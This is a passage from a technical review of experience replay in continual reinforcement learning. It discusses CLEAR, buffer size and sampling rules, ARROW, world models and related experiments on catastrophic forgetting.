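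Even storing all past data does not guarantee that a network will retain old tasks. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, study a network with one hidden layer that learns a sequence of two-class problems and trains on all past data each time. Every input consists of a useful signal and random noise, and the network can learn the signal or memorize the noise of individual examples. They prove that, despite full replay, the network can learn a task and later fall to near chance on it if the noise from later tasks outweighs the signal it has built up for the earlier one. A task that the network failed to learn at first can also recover if later tasks share enough of its signal, which is positive backward transfer produced by replay. Putting tasks with strong signals first helps in both respects.

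These theorems assume a particular network and noise model, as well as supervised labels, so they give no threshold for a robot or a game. But they undermine the assumption that an agent with all its old data cannot forget. Replay can also hinder learning of the new task. Increasing the share of old data reduces the weight of the new task's gradient, and in image classification, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that abundant memory reduced forgetting but also made the network less able to learn new tasks.

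## Controlled experiments on replay and buffer size

In theory, replay can prevent forgetting but can also fail, and the theorems don't establish how much experience a reinforcement learning agent must store. Experiments can help answer this by changing one factor at a time, such as the amount stored or the share of old data in each update. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues varied both on the same tasks in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), after checking that forgetting was the problem.

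### Separate, simultaneous and sequential training

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks from DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a collection of 3D environments. One task involved exploring, one collecting objects in rooms, and one solving a puzzle with keys and doors. They trained the agents in three ways. In separate training, each task had its own network. In simultaneous training, a single network learned from all three tasks at once. In sequential training, a single network learned one task at a time and cycled through the three repeatedly. Each task received the same total amount of experience under all three methods.

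The agents were tested on all tasks throughout training, and their score on each task was their average reward over the whole run. An agent that forgets a task and relearns it in every cycle therefore gets a low score, even if it does well at the end.

| Task | Separate training | Simultaneous training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 29.24 | 32.35 | 17.99 |
| Collecting objects | 8.79 | 8.81 | 5.01 |
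| Keys and doors | 19.91 | 20.56 | 10.87 |

If the tasks conflicted, one network trained on all of them would do worse than three separate networks. It did slightly better on every task, perhaps because the tasks share image processing and basic habits such as moving around. Sequential training scored 38% to 45% below separate training, and performance on a task dropped as soon as training moved to another. The network could hold all three skills, so the loss came from the order of training. Rolnick and colleagues compare task conflict to learning to drive on the left while also learning to drive on the right, and forgetting to learning to drive and then not driving for years. (They call the conflict "interference", a word that Bengio and colleagues use for the dot product of two gradients.)

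These scores don't measure backward transfer, because they also reflect how fast the agent learns and include the time before it first trains on a task, when a sequential agent can hardly do well. That delay explains little of the gap, though, because CLEAR, Rolnick and colleagues' replay method, had the same delay and scored nearly as well as the separate networks.

### How CLEAR works

CLEAR stands for Continual Learning with Experience And Replay. It uses the training system that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*, in which many workers play the environment with copies of the policy and one central learner updates the weights. CLEAR adds a buffer to each worker, and training repeats these steps:

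1. A worker plays a short stretch of an episode and stores it. Besides the observations, actions and rewards, it stores the action probabilities and value estimates that the network produced at the time.
2. The worker draws a random old stretch from its buffer and sends it to the learner together with the new one.
3. The learner keeps either the new or the old stretch from each pair, in a proportion fixed in advance, normally half and half.
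4. The learner applies the usual actor-critic losses to everything it kept, and two additional cloning losses to the old stretches only.

Old data need a correction because an older policy, μ, chose the actions, while the learner wants to improve the current policy, π. The correction, called V-trace, weights each step by the ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x), which is below 1 if the current policy is less likely to take action a in state x than the old policy was. For a stretch of n steps starting at time s, the critic's new target is

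v_s = V(x_s) + sum over t from s to s+n−1 of γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × ρ_t × (r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t))

The last bracket is the TD error at step t. Both ρ_t and c_t are the ratio at step t, cut off at an upper limit. Espeholt and colleagues show that, when a table stores the values, the limit on ρ determines which policy's values the critic converges to, while the limit on c affects only how fast it converges. The critic converges to π's values if ρ has no limit, and to those of a policy between μ and π if it has one. The limit on c affects the speed by restricting how strongly later errors change earlier estimates. If the two policies are identical and the limits are at least 1, every ratio equals 1 and the target becomes the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so the same formula works for new and old data.

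With a single step, the target is V(x) + ρ × (TD error). If the old policy pushed with probability 0.8 and the current one pushes with probability 0.2, the ratio is 0.25 and the target moves only a quarter of the way. The actor's update has the same factor:

L_policy = −ρ_s × log π(a_s|x_s) × (r_s + γv_(s+1) − V(x_s))

Minimizing this loss makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. Espeholt and colleagues designed V-trace for small differences between policies, which arise because the workers' copies of the policy are a few updates behind the learner's. Rolnick and colleagues found that V-trace also worked on replayed data.

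It has a weakness, however. Once an agent has almost stopped taking the right action in an old task, the ratio for that action is close to zero, and replaying it changes very little. The cloning losses do not contain the ratio:

L_policy-cloning = sum over a of μ(a|x) × log(μ(a|x)/π(a|x))

L_value-cloning = (V(x) − V_old(x))²

The policy-cloning loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current action probabilities have moved from the stored ones. The value-cloning loss similarly measures how far the critic's estimate has moved from the stored value, V_old. Suppose there are two actions with stored probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the current policy gives the first action a probability of 0.5, its V-trace ratio is 0.56 and the policy-cloning loss is 0.37. At a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 0.011 and the loss is 3.8. As the policy drifts, cloning therefore pulls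 it back more strongly, while the corrected reward signal weakens. Rolnick and colleagues gave policy cloning a weight of 0.01 and value cloning 0.005, compared with 1 for the policy loss and 0.5 for the value loss. They also expect cloning to make the V-trace updates less noisy by keeping the current and stored policies similar, but they present this as an intuition that needs further study.

The agent clones the behaviour recorded in its buffer, including its early mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues argue that this does little lasting harm, because experience from better policies makes up a growing share of the buffer as training continues. They acknowledge that preserving old behaviour could hurt if, for example, a task's available actions changed. Unlike EWC, CLEAR does not require information about when one task ends and another begins.

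### Cloning and the mixing ratio

Rolnick and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method on the same three tasks:

| Version of CLEAR | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half new, half replayed | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| The same without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| 75% new, 25% replayed | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| 100% replayed | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

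Rolnick and colleagues treat separate and simultaneous training as upper bounds, but the standard version outscored separate training on the exploring task. It scored 9% below separate training on the other two tasks, and its learning curves showed little or no drop when the task changed.

Replay accounted for most of CLEAR's improvement over sequential training. Without cloning, the agent kept about 80% of that gain on the exploration and keys-and-doors tasks, and 93% on the object-collection task.

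The agent also kept 92% to 96% of the gain when only a quarter of its training data was replayed, though its learning curves still showed some forgetting. The old tasks made up less than a quarter of the data, because the buffer also holds experience from the current task. Once the agent has spent equal time on all three tasks, a third of a uniform buffer comes from the current one. Each of the other two then makes up about 17% of the training data when half is replayed, and about 8% when a quarter is.

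These shares are far below the 67% and 89% that Dipu and colleagues' formula required in the linear example. But that formula covers only one step, and an agent can apparently tolerate small rises in the old loss if later replay reverses them.

Training only on replayed data prevented forgetting very well but slowed learning, especially on the keys and doors task. New experience entered the buffer, but the agent learned from it only when it was sampled. This version also showed that replay can improve a skill as well as preserve it. Performance on each task kept rising even while the agent collected data from another, so the agent was still learning from the stored rewards.

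Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether a growing store of old data makes new tasks harder to learn. They inserted a fourth DMLab task, the probe, at different points in the cycle of the other three. An agent trained on half new and half replayed data learned the probe equally well wherever it appeared, as did an agent without replay. With 100% replay, the agent did markedly worse the later the probe appeared.

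The probe's share of the training data explains the difference. Suppose all training periods are equally long and the buffer is a uniform sample of all experience so far. Halfway through its own training period, the probe makes up 14% of the buffer if it is the fourth task and 5% if it is the tenth. These are also its shares of the training data for an agent that trains only on replay. With half-and-half mixing, half of the training data is new experience from the probe, which raises its total share to 57% for the fourth task and 53% for the tenth.

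### Shrinking the buffer

CLEAR's buffer normally holds half as many frames as the agent experiences during the whole run. When the buffer fills up, CLEAR uses reservoir sampling to choose what to keep. Each stretch of experience gets a random number between 0 and 1 on arrival, and the buffer keeps the stretches with the highest numbers. Since the numbers don't depend on age, every past stretch is equally likely to be in the buffer.

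Rolnick and colleagues compared three capacities in a run of 900 million frames:

| Buffer capacity | Share of the run | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 million | 50% | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| 50 million | 5.6% | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| 5 million | 0.6% | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

A buffer 90 times smaller lowered the exploring score by 3% and barely changed the other two, though the learning curves for the smallest buffer showed some forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the few examples it kept. This is plausible because, with half-and-half mixing, the learner replays about 450 million frames over the run. On average, it draws from each slot once in the largest buffer, nine times in the middle one and 90 times in the smallest.

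Even the smallest buffer held 5 million frames, or about 1.7 million for each of the three tasks, so the experiment gives no evidence about agents that can store only a few hundred episodes. It does show that storing half of all frames was unnecessary for these tasks.

Each result is the mean of only three runs, so a difference such as 8.00 against 7.79 may be due to chance. The experiments also used only three tasks, or four with the probe, and simultaneous training had already shown that they were compatible. Most importantly, the tasks recurred. An agent that had begun to forget one would soon collect fresh experience of it, so the sweep does not show how long a small buffer can preserve performance on a task that never returns.

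Repeated cycles also favour methods that relearn quickly. Rolnick and colleagues compared CLEAR with other methods on a repeating sequence of six Atari games. The agent without any protection against forgetting forgot a great deal, but it recovered so fast that it earned a higher average reward than EWC on some games. CLEAR, with a quarter of the data replayed, did much better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress, which uses EWC to consolidate the network after each task.

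Three years later, Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) independently rebuilt CLEAR in *CORA* and ran it on the same six games for two cycles, or 600 million frames. Their buffer had room for only 25 million frames, 4% of the run, whereas the original study had stored 750 million over five cycles. Their version still outscored the published one on almost every game. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the buffer, because they also used a newer implementation of IMPALA.

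Powers and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the best earlier score, divided by the highest score in the run and multiplied by ten. On Atari, forgetting was 5.6 without protection and 1.1 with CLEAR. It was even lower with EWC, at 0.7, but EWC failed to learn the later games. CLEAR also reduced forgetting from 2.2 to 0.7 on six Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically, and from 2.8 to 0.9 on 15 tasks from the dungeon game MiniHack.

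It did less well at learning new tasks. It failed to learn one Procgen game that the other methods learned, and it did poorly on the later MiniHack tasks. The probe experiment had suggested that a new task's position in the sequence does not matter. The MiniHack result may mean that position does matter over 15 tasks, but the later tasks were also harder, so position may not be the cause.

### Four parking tasks

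Nolle and colleagues recently studied forgetting in tasks that do not recur. A simulated car has to park in a marked space without crashing or running out of time. The four tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. The researchers trained each agent on the tasks in that order, with 500,000 steps per task. They chose the reward function and training settings on perpendicular parking and kept them for the other three tasks, as would be necessary if the later tasks were unknown.

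The experiments compared three algorithms: on-policy PPO, off-policy SAC and model-based Drama. Wang, Dusparic and colleagues introduced Drama in a 2024 paper of the same name. Drama learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on experience that this model generates. The results are averages of five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

PPO and Drama began to lose perpendicular parking as soon as they moved on to the first diagonal task. SAC kept it throughout that task and started to lose it only around step 1.25 million, halfway through the third task. When Nolle and colleagues reversed the task order, PPO and Drama again forgot after each switch, while SAC again retained earlier tasks for longer. But all three agents reached lower success rates on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than in the original order. Starting with parallel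 parking seems to have left them with a bias that made the other tasks harder to learn. In an earlier study with PPO alone, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained in the reversed order learned none of the four tasks.

Every agent struggled with parallel parking, even when it was the only task. The reward depended partly on the angle between the car and its goal, so a car parked neatly but facing the wrong way had to turn through 180° to earn the full reward. PPO learned the task only after the researchers changed the reward function and retuned the training settings. PPO's low scores on parallel parking in the main experiments are therefore not a sign of forgetting.

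To check whether one network could hold all four skills, Nolle and colleagues also interleaved the tasks, choosing one at random for each episode. After 2 million steps, each agent did about as well on each task as an agent trained on that task alone. As with simultaneous training in DMLab, this points to forgetting rather than task conflict. Nolle and colleagues add that the result supports the idea that a large enough replay buffer could retain every policy. The evidence for that is weaker, because PPO also succeeded with interleaved tasks and has no replay buffer. All the agents had fresh experience of every task, which a buffer cannot supply.

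SAC's advantage over PPO does not isolate the effect of replay either, since the two algorithms differ in much more than their use of old data. Drama also has a replay buffer, which makes the effect of replay even harder to judge. Wang and colleagues train Drama's world model on stored experience and start each imagined episode from a stored sequence. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the world model may carry over between tasks while the policy remains specific to one task and is overwritten.

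Drama's sampling rule may also contribute. Drama picks data for its world model with probability proportional to e^(−v), where v is the number of times an item has already been used. An item used five times is about 150 times less likely to be drawn than an unused one. If the parking experiments kept this rule, new experience would have crowded old experience out of training after every switch, even with all the old data still in the buffer.

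Nolle and colleagues did not give PPO a buffer, because data from outdated policies can mislead an on-policy algorithm. CLEAR shows that a correction such as V-trace can make old data usable, but Nolle and colleagues tried EWC instead. It raised PPO's backward transfer only from −0.904 to −0.764 at best. The average leaves out the last task, parallel parking, so the agent without EWC had lost nearly everything it could lose. Raising the penalty strength λ from 0.5 to 10 changed backward transfer by less than 0.01. They also varied how quickly the penalties for older tasks fade. Slow fading gave −0.813, worse than the −0.773 and −0.764 from faster fading, although it should protect those tasks best. With five runs and no published spread, these differences may be noise.

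The 2025 study offers a possible reason for EWC's weakness. Agents trained on single parking tasks relied on different weights in the first layer, but an agent trained on the tasks in sequence relied on nearly the same weights for all of them. EWC works best when a new task can use weights that the old tasks don't need, and this agent apparently did not learn new tasks that way.

### First-in-first-out and reservoir buffers

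In the parking study, SAC's replay buffer held the most recent 1 million steps. At step 1.25 million, it contained everything from step 250,000 onwards. Perpendicular parking had ended at step 500,000, so 25% of the buffer came from that task. By step 1.5 million, the buffer held no data from perpendicular parking.

A reservoir of the same size would have held a uniform sample of all the steps so far. At step 1.25 million, 500,000 of those steps had been perpendicular parking, which is 40%. The table follows that share through the run:

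| Step | Point in training | First-in-first-out | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | End of task 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | End of task 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,250,000 | Middle of task 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 1,500,000 | End of task 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 2,000,000 | End of task 4 | 0% | 25% |

The two buffers are identical until step 1 million because neither has had to discard anything. This fits Nolle and colleagues' explanation that SAC was in effect training on both tasks together until the buffer filled up, and that it forgot the first task as that task's data disappeared.

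The study used only one buffer size, so it does not show that 25% is the minimum share an agent needs. The buffer filled up at step 1 million, just as the third task began. SAC may have started to forget because it was losing old data, because the new task moved its weights in a more harmful direction, or both. Runs with a buffer of 500,000 or 2 million steps would have separated these explanations.

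The two buffers also differ in the quality of the behaviour they store, which the percentages don't show. The 250,000 steps left in the first-in-first-out buffer all came from the second half of training on perpendicular parking, when the agent was already fairly good at it. A reservoir would also contain crashes and other failures from the first half. Failures help a critic learn that bad actions have low value, but they are poor training data for behavioural cloning.

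A reservoir also has a disadvantage for an agent like SAC, which takes all of its training data from the buffer. Halfway through the fourth task, parallel parking, data from that task would make up only 14% of a reservoir, compared with 25% of the first-in-first-out buffer. Each new task would make up a smaller share of the training data, as it does for CLEAR with 100% replay. CLEAR otherwise avoids this by mixing in new experience separately. *ARROW* (2026) combines both kinds of buffer in a model-based agent, with about 262,000 observations in each.

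### What capacity determines

A first-in-first-out buffer with a capacity of B steps loses the last of a task's data B steps after training on that task ends. To keep any data from the first of ten 500,000-step tasks until the end of the sequence, the parking agent would have needed a buffer of more than 4.5 million steps. Increasing the capacity only delays the loss unless the buffer can hold the entire history.

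In a reservoir buffer, capacity does not affect a task's share of the data. A task that accounts for n of the t steps so far makes up about n/t of the buffer. The capacity B determines how many different examples of the task remain, about B × n/t. After 100 equally long tasks, a reservoir of 1 million steps contains about 10,000 from each. This may be enough examples, but if training mixes new and replayed data equally, each old task supplies only 0.5% of the training data, regardless of capacity. If that is too little, the agent has to replay more, learn more from each example, or choose its examples better.

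*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) varies buffer size and replay frequency separately. Its robots learned from recorded data, not from reward. Larger buffers and more frequent replay both improved retention. Backward transfer was about −0.21 at a replay frequency of 0.05, −0.09 at 0.1 and slightly positive at 0.2. Replaying too often hindered learning on new tasks.

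A replay frequency of 5% can also be enough. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a series of algorithmic reasoning tasks. The model's final average score was 49.9% without replay and 64.5% with a replay ratio of 0.05, close to the 65.3% of a model trained on all tasks together. Ratios of 0.20 and 0.50 gave slightly lower scores, but no lower than 63.2%. Replay seems to have helped mainly with learning the tasks rather than retaining them, because backward transfer was already slightly positive without replay, at +1.6 percentage points. The model trained without replay had learned the earlier tasks less well in the first place.

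*Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) also finds that more replay is not always better. Evolution strategies improve a policy by trying random changes to its weights. On a sequence of three simulated walking and swimming robots, a replay budget of 12 such changes gave weak retention, while a budget of 288 made the later tasks harder to learn. A budget of 192 gave the best balance between retention and learning later tasks.

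*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent sweep of buffer size in continual reinforcement learning. In its system, a large pretrained model proposes robot movements, and a small actor and critic learn to refine them. The robot learned three simulated assembly tasks in turn: threading a nut, inserting a peg and meshing gears. The sweep varied how many of the last episodes the system kept after each task, from 10 to 200. During later tasks, half of the actor's training samples came from these stored episodes, and the actor learned to reproduce the actions it would have chosen before the new task began.

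| Episodes kept per task | Forgetting at the end | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.847 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.869 |
| 50 | 0.104 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.925 |
| 200 | 0.083 | 0.903 |

Forgetting fell by two thirds as the buffer grew from 10 to 100 episodes, so capacity clearly matters at these small sizes. The slight rise at 200 is weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that more replay can hurt. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same system with 100 episodes on the same task sequence has a forgetting score of 0.037. That differs from the 100-episode score in this experiment by 0.025, more than the 0.021 difference between 100 and 200 episodes.

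The same paper has a stronger result on how the agent uses its memory. Kim and colleagues compared their method, which trains the actor by cloning stored episodes, with ordinary experience replay, which kept the same number of episodes but trained the actor on them with the reinforcement learning objective. Averaged over four orders of the three tasks, forgetting was 0.068 with cloning, 0.516 with ordinary replay and 0.409 without any replay, so ordinary replay was no better than none. Kim and colleagues argue that a critic cannot reliably estimate the value of actions in an old task from so few episodes, and that training the actor on those estimates then damages the old skill.

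In the DMLab experiments, by contrast, replay without cloning provided most of the benefit. The two systems differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that even the smallest DMLab buffer held more than a million frames per task. An agent that copies its earlier actions may need only a hundred episodes of a task, while one that must relearn from stored rewards which actions are good may need far more.

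## Experiments on what to keep when memory is limited

Even the smallest buffer in Rolnick and colleagues' sweep held 5 million frames, and reservoir sampling filled it at random. An agent with much less memory might do better by choosing what to keep. Several studies have tested this by fixing the size of the memory and varying what it stores.

### Selection rules

Most selection rules score each experience and discard the lowest-scoring one when the memory is full. An experience is usually a single transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

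| Rule | Score | What the memory ends up holding |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Time of arrival | The latest experience |
| Surprise | Size of the TD error | Transitions whose value the agent predicted badly |
| Reward | Size of the discounted return from that step onward | Steps close to large gains or losses |
| Distribution matching | A random number | A uniform sample of the whole history (reservoir sampling) |
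| Coverage | Minus the number of stored experiences within a distance d | An even spread over the states visited |

Suppose a robot arm hovers for 900 steps, spends 100 steps closing a tap, and can store 100 steps in total. Distribution matching keeps about 90 hovering steps and 10 closing steps. Selecting for coverage keeps fewer hovering steps if they all look alike, which leaves more room for closing steps. Selecting by reward keeps mainly the last steps before the tap closes.

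*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) appears to be the first direct comparison of these rules in continual reinforcement learning. A simulated car at a junction without traffic signals had to decide when to go and when to wait. The five tasks were a right turn, two kinds of left turn, driving straight across, and crossing a six-lane road. A Q-learning network trained on the tasks in a fixed order, with 10,000 experiences from each.

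With an unlimited buffer, the network retained the tasks and did better than separate networks each trained on one task for equally long. With a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences, it forgot earlier tasks. Isele and Cosgun then paired a small first-in-first-out buffer with a long-term memory and tested each of the other four rules for choosing what the long-term memory kept. Selecting experiences by surprise or reward still led to catastrophic forgetting. Distribution matching and coverage prevented it and performed nearly as well as the unlimited buffer, with distribution matching slightly ahead.

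Isele and Cosgun suggest that selecting experiences by surprise fails because it stores what the network has not yet learned, and so poorly represents what it has learned. Storing the least surprising experiences did not work well either. Selecting by reward keeps the successful ending but leaves out many of the steps that led to it, so the network cannot learn which earlier actions deserve credit. The small buffer of recent experiences also mattered, since the network performed acceptably with long-term memory alone but better with both.

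Distribution matching also came first in a grid world and in a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks. On the digits, however, surprise worked fairly well and coverage did worse than usual, probably because distances between images are hard to define. The driving results come from only three runs per method, so the small gap between distribution matching and coverage may be chance, though the failure of surprise and reward was much clearer.

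### ARROW: two buffers for a world model

In an agent with a world model, such as Drama, the replay buffer affects the policy only indirectly, because the actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates. If the buffer loses its data from a task, the world model may stop predicting that task correctly, leaving the actor without accurate sequences to learn from.

Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the selection rules to DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model. They chose what the buffer stores separately from what each training batch draws from it, using reservoir sampling and coverage for storage. For the batches, they tried favouring uncertain or highly rewarded episodes, or mixing recent and older experience equally. Their best configuration outperformed earlier methods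 that work without task labels. Nijjer (2026) notes in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* that favouring rewarded episodes did not help in those experiments and could make new tasks harder to learn.

Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, gave the newer DreamerV3 a more memory-efficient buffer, and *ARROW* (March 2026) develops that design. ARROW has a first-in-first-out buffer and a long-term reservoir, each with room for 512 chunks of 512 consecutive steps. Together they hold 2^19 (about 524,000) observations. Each training batch comes from one of the two buffers, chosen with equal probability. Storing chunks instead of whole episodes lets a small memory hold pieces of more episodes.

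The researchers compared ARROW with DreamerV3 and with TES-SAC, a variant of soft actor-critic that adjusts how much the agent explores. Each of these two baselines used a single first-in-first-out buffer of 2^19 observations. The researchers left out CLEAR because even its smallest tested buffer was about ten times larger. They used two sets of tasks, one of six Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro) and one of six versions of the platform game CoinRun that differ in backgrounds, graphics and camera position.

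A run lasted 8.84 million frames, or about 1.5 million per task. If each frame adds one observation, DreamerV3's buffer loses the last of a task's data about a third of the way through the next task. At the end of the sequence, ARROW's reservoir still holds about 85 chunks from each task.

The table gives medians over five runs. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 is the level ARROW reaches when it trains on that task alone.

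| Tasks and order | Forgetting, ARROW | Forgetting, DreamerV3 | Final score, ARROW | Final score, DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, default | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.553 | −0.029 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.264 | 0.893 | 0.811 | 0.012 |
| CoinRun, default | 0.154 | 0.416 | 0.672 | 0.847 |
| CoinRun, reversed | −0.062 | 0.340 | 1.121 | 0.888 |

In the default order on Atari, the twentyfold difference in forgetting is partly an effect of the scale. DreamerV3 did unusually well on Frostbite, far above ARROW's single-task level, so its score could fall much further. In the reversed order, the difference is about threefold. The final scores are better evidence. In both orders, DreamerV3 ended at the level of random play, while ARROW kept more than half of its single-task performance.

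TES-SAC also had low forgetting scores on Atari, 0.192 and 0.217, but it had hardly learned the games. It did learn CoinRun, and in the reversed order it forgot no more than ARROW, though its final score was only 0.660.

In a further experiment, the agents went through the default sequence twice, with half as much training per visit. On Atari, ARROW's score on a task dropped by 0.081 between the end of the first visit and the start of the second, compared with 1.121 for DreamerV3. On CoinRun, the drops were 0.023 and 0.184. The researchers also measured recovery, the score after the second visit divided by the score after the first. On Atari, recovery was 2.45 for ARROW and 0.73 for DreamerV3. On CoinRun, DreamerV3 recovered slightly more than ARROW, 1.21 against 1.16. As the researchers acknowledge, the first visit may have been too short to learn the game, so a value above 1 doesn't necessarily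 mean that the agent benefited from remembering.

ARROW's main weakness is learning new tasks. In the default Atari order, its forward transfer was −0.19, compared with 0.61 for DreamerV3, which also reached higher peaks on Frostbite and Seaquest. DreamerV3 had better forward transfer in both CoinRun orders too. In the default CoinRun order, it forgot more than ARROW but learned enough to finish with a higher average score. ARROW draws about half of its batches from the long-term buffer, which leaves less training for the current task.

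Changing the split between the buffers shows the same trade-off. As the reservoir's share of the memory rose from 25% to 50% and 75%, forgetting in the default Atari order fell from 0.341 to 0.115 and 0.019, but forward transfer also fell, from −0.09 to −0.19 and −0.47. On CoinRun in the default order, the 25% reservoir was best on every measure. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the split probably matters less than having a reservoir at all.

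DreamerV3 uses the same kind of network and the same amount of memory as ARROW, so ARROW's advantage comes from how it fills and samples that memory. A world model alone did not prevent forgetting on Atari, just as it did not for Drama in the parking study. The experiments did not compare ARROW's reservoir with coverage or another long-term rule for what to keep, so they do not show that the reservoir is better. The Atari results also depend on scaling each game's rewards by a factor calculated beforehand from single-task runs, so someone has to know the games in advance, even though the agent receives no task label.

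### When the world model remembers and the actor forgets

Nijjer tested whether an accurate world model also preserves the policy, as work on replay for world models has largely assumed. A DreamerV3 agent that never discarded data learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence. In all three runs, it retained three tasks but lost the second, which required finding a way through a walled grid. Its final returns on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. The buffer still held all of that task's data, so no storage rule could have prevented the loss.

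The world model still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in the lost task about as well as it did right after learning the task, and the critic still gave the task's states high values. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined sequences, without any new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs. Behavioural cloning of the best quarter of the imagined sequences restored it in all three within 7,500 updates.

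Nijjer next added this cloning to normal training, with 50 updates for each old task after every 2,000 environment steps. The agent then retained all four tasks in every run, and later all eight tasks of a longer sequence. Cloning successful real episodes from the buffer also worked, though less well. On the previously forgotten task, the average return was 0.37 with plain replay, 0.68 with cloned real episodes and 0.82 with cloned imagined ones. Most of the gain therefore came from the training loss, and the world model added a smaller amount.

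Imagined experience needs its own selection rule. One of the four tasks involved lava, and its episodes lasted about 10 steps, but the world model always imagined 15. Nijjer's first scoring rule kept adding value after the imagined episode had ended, so the agent walked into the lava in 10% to 38% of the sequences chosen for cloning. A new rule ignored everything after the episode ended and ranked sequences that reached a reward above those that were only expected to lead to one. This made performance on the lava task much steadier.

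The evidence is limited to small grid worlds, three runs and one task order for each sequence length. It doesn't contradict the ARROW results, because DreamerV3's buffer no longer held any data from the old Atari games, whereas Nijjer's agent still had all its data but failed to turn them into behaviour.

### Selecting from recorded data

Gai, Wang and He (2023), in *OER*, also compared selection with the training loss, in a setting where the agent never acts. It receives a set of recorded data for each task and may keep 1,000 samples from it when the next task begins. The recordings may contain a lot of behaviour that the trained policy would never produce, so Gai and colleagues choose samples that follow the policy:

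1. Start from one of the task's initial states and take the action that the trained policy prefers.
2. Predict the next state with a learned model of the task.
3. Find the recorded state closest to the prediction, store it, and continue from there.

Returning to a recorded state at every step stops the model's errors from building up. If the model's prediction is too uncertain, the method follows the recorded behaviour instead.

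They tested the method on simulated ants, walkers and cheetahs, with five tasks for each. The data came either from a policy of medium quality or from a mixture of that policy and random behaviour. The average final returns for the ant and the walker were:

| Data and samples kept per task | Ant, random selection | Ant, model-based selection | Walker, random selection | Walker, model-based selection |
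|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 1,000 | 846 | 1,316 | 615 | 1,271 |
| Medium, 1,000 | 1,189 | 1,216 | 1,103 | 1,193 |
| Medium, 10,000 | 1,375 | 1,367 | 1,566 | 1,578 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that selection stops mattering when the buffer is large, because random selection did about as well as careful selection at 10,000 samples. But they tested the larger buffer only on medium-quality data, where random selection was already close at 1,000. Data quality made a bigger difference. Careful selection more than doubled the walker's return on mixed data, and they did not test whether 10,000 random samples would have closed that gap.

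Gai and colleagues also tried choosing what to keep by surprise, reward, coverage and two rules of their own. Random selection had a higher average return than all of these methods in five of the six combinations of robot and data.

Changing the training loss had a larger effect than any selection rule. In the usual approach, one policy is trained both to maximize the critic's estimates on the new task and to copy stored actions from the old ones. Gai and colleagues train a separate network on the new task, and the main policy then clones both that network and the stored samples. With 10,000 randomly selected samples per task, this method raised the ant's average return from −295 to 1,375. Part of the improvement came from better learning rather than better retention, because the agent with the usual loss often failed to learn the new tasks.

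These results and Nijjer's suggest that the memory most needs to contain data from the old tasks, which keeping only the most recent data does not ensure. Once the memory contains such data, how the policy learns from it seems to matter more than which samples are kept, unless the memory is small and much of the available data is poor.

### Endpoint Replay: keeping transitions connected

Another weakness of storing single transitions is that replay cannot correct the estimated value of a next state if the memory holds no transition that starts there, as in the three-state chain in the theory section. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues (2026) call a target based on such an estimate "unanchored".

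Their remedy is to store jumps of n steps, each of which begins where the previous one ended. The target for a jump from state s_t is

r_(t+1) + γr_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n) + γ^n Q(s_(t+n), a_(t+n))

With n = 10, the memory needs one entry for every ten steps, and nearly every state that supplies a target is also updated itself. The rewards inside an old jump reflect an older and usually worse policy, which makes the targets too low. To compensate, the loss penalizes an estimate more for being below its target than for being above it. In highly random environments, this can overvalue actions that led to high rewards by luck, and the method is proven to find the best policy only in environments without randomness.

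Panahi and colleagues trained an agent on Pinball, a game of steering a ball past obstacles, and then replaced its buffer of 10,000 transitions with a memory of 1,000. Performance declined when the memory held isolated transitions, whether chosen at regular intervals or by reservoir sampling, but dipped and soon recovered when it held connected jumps.

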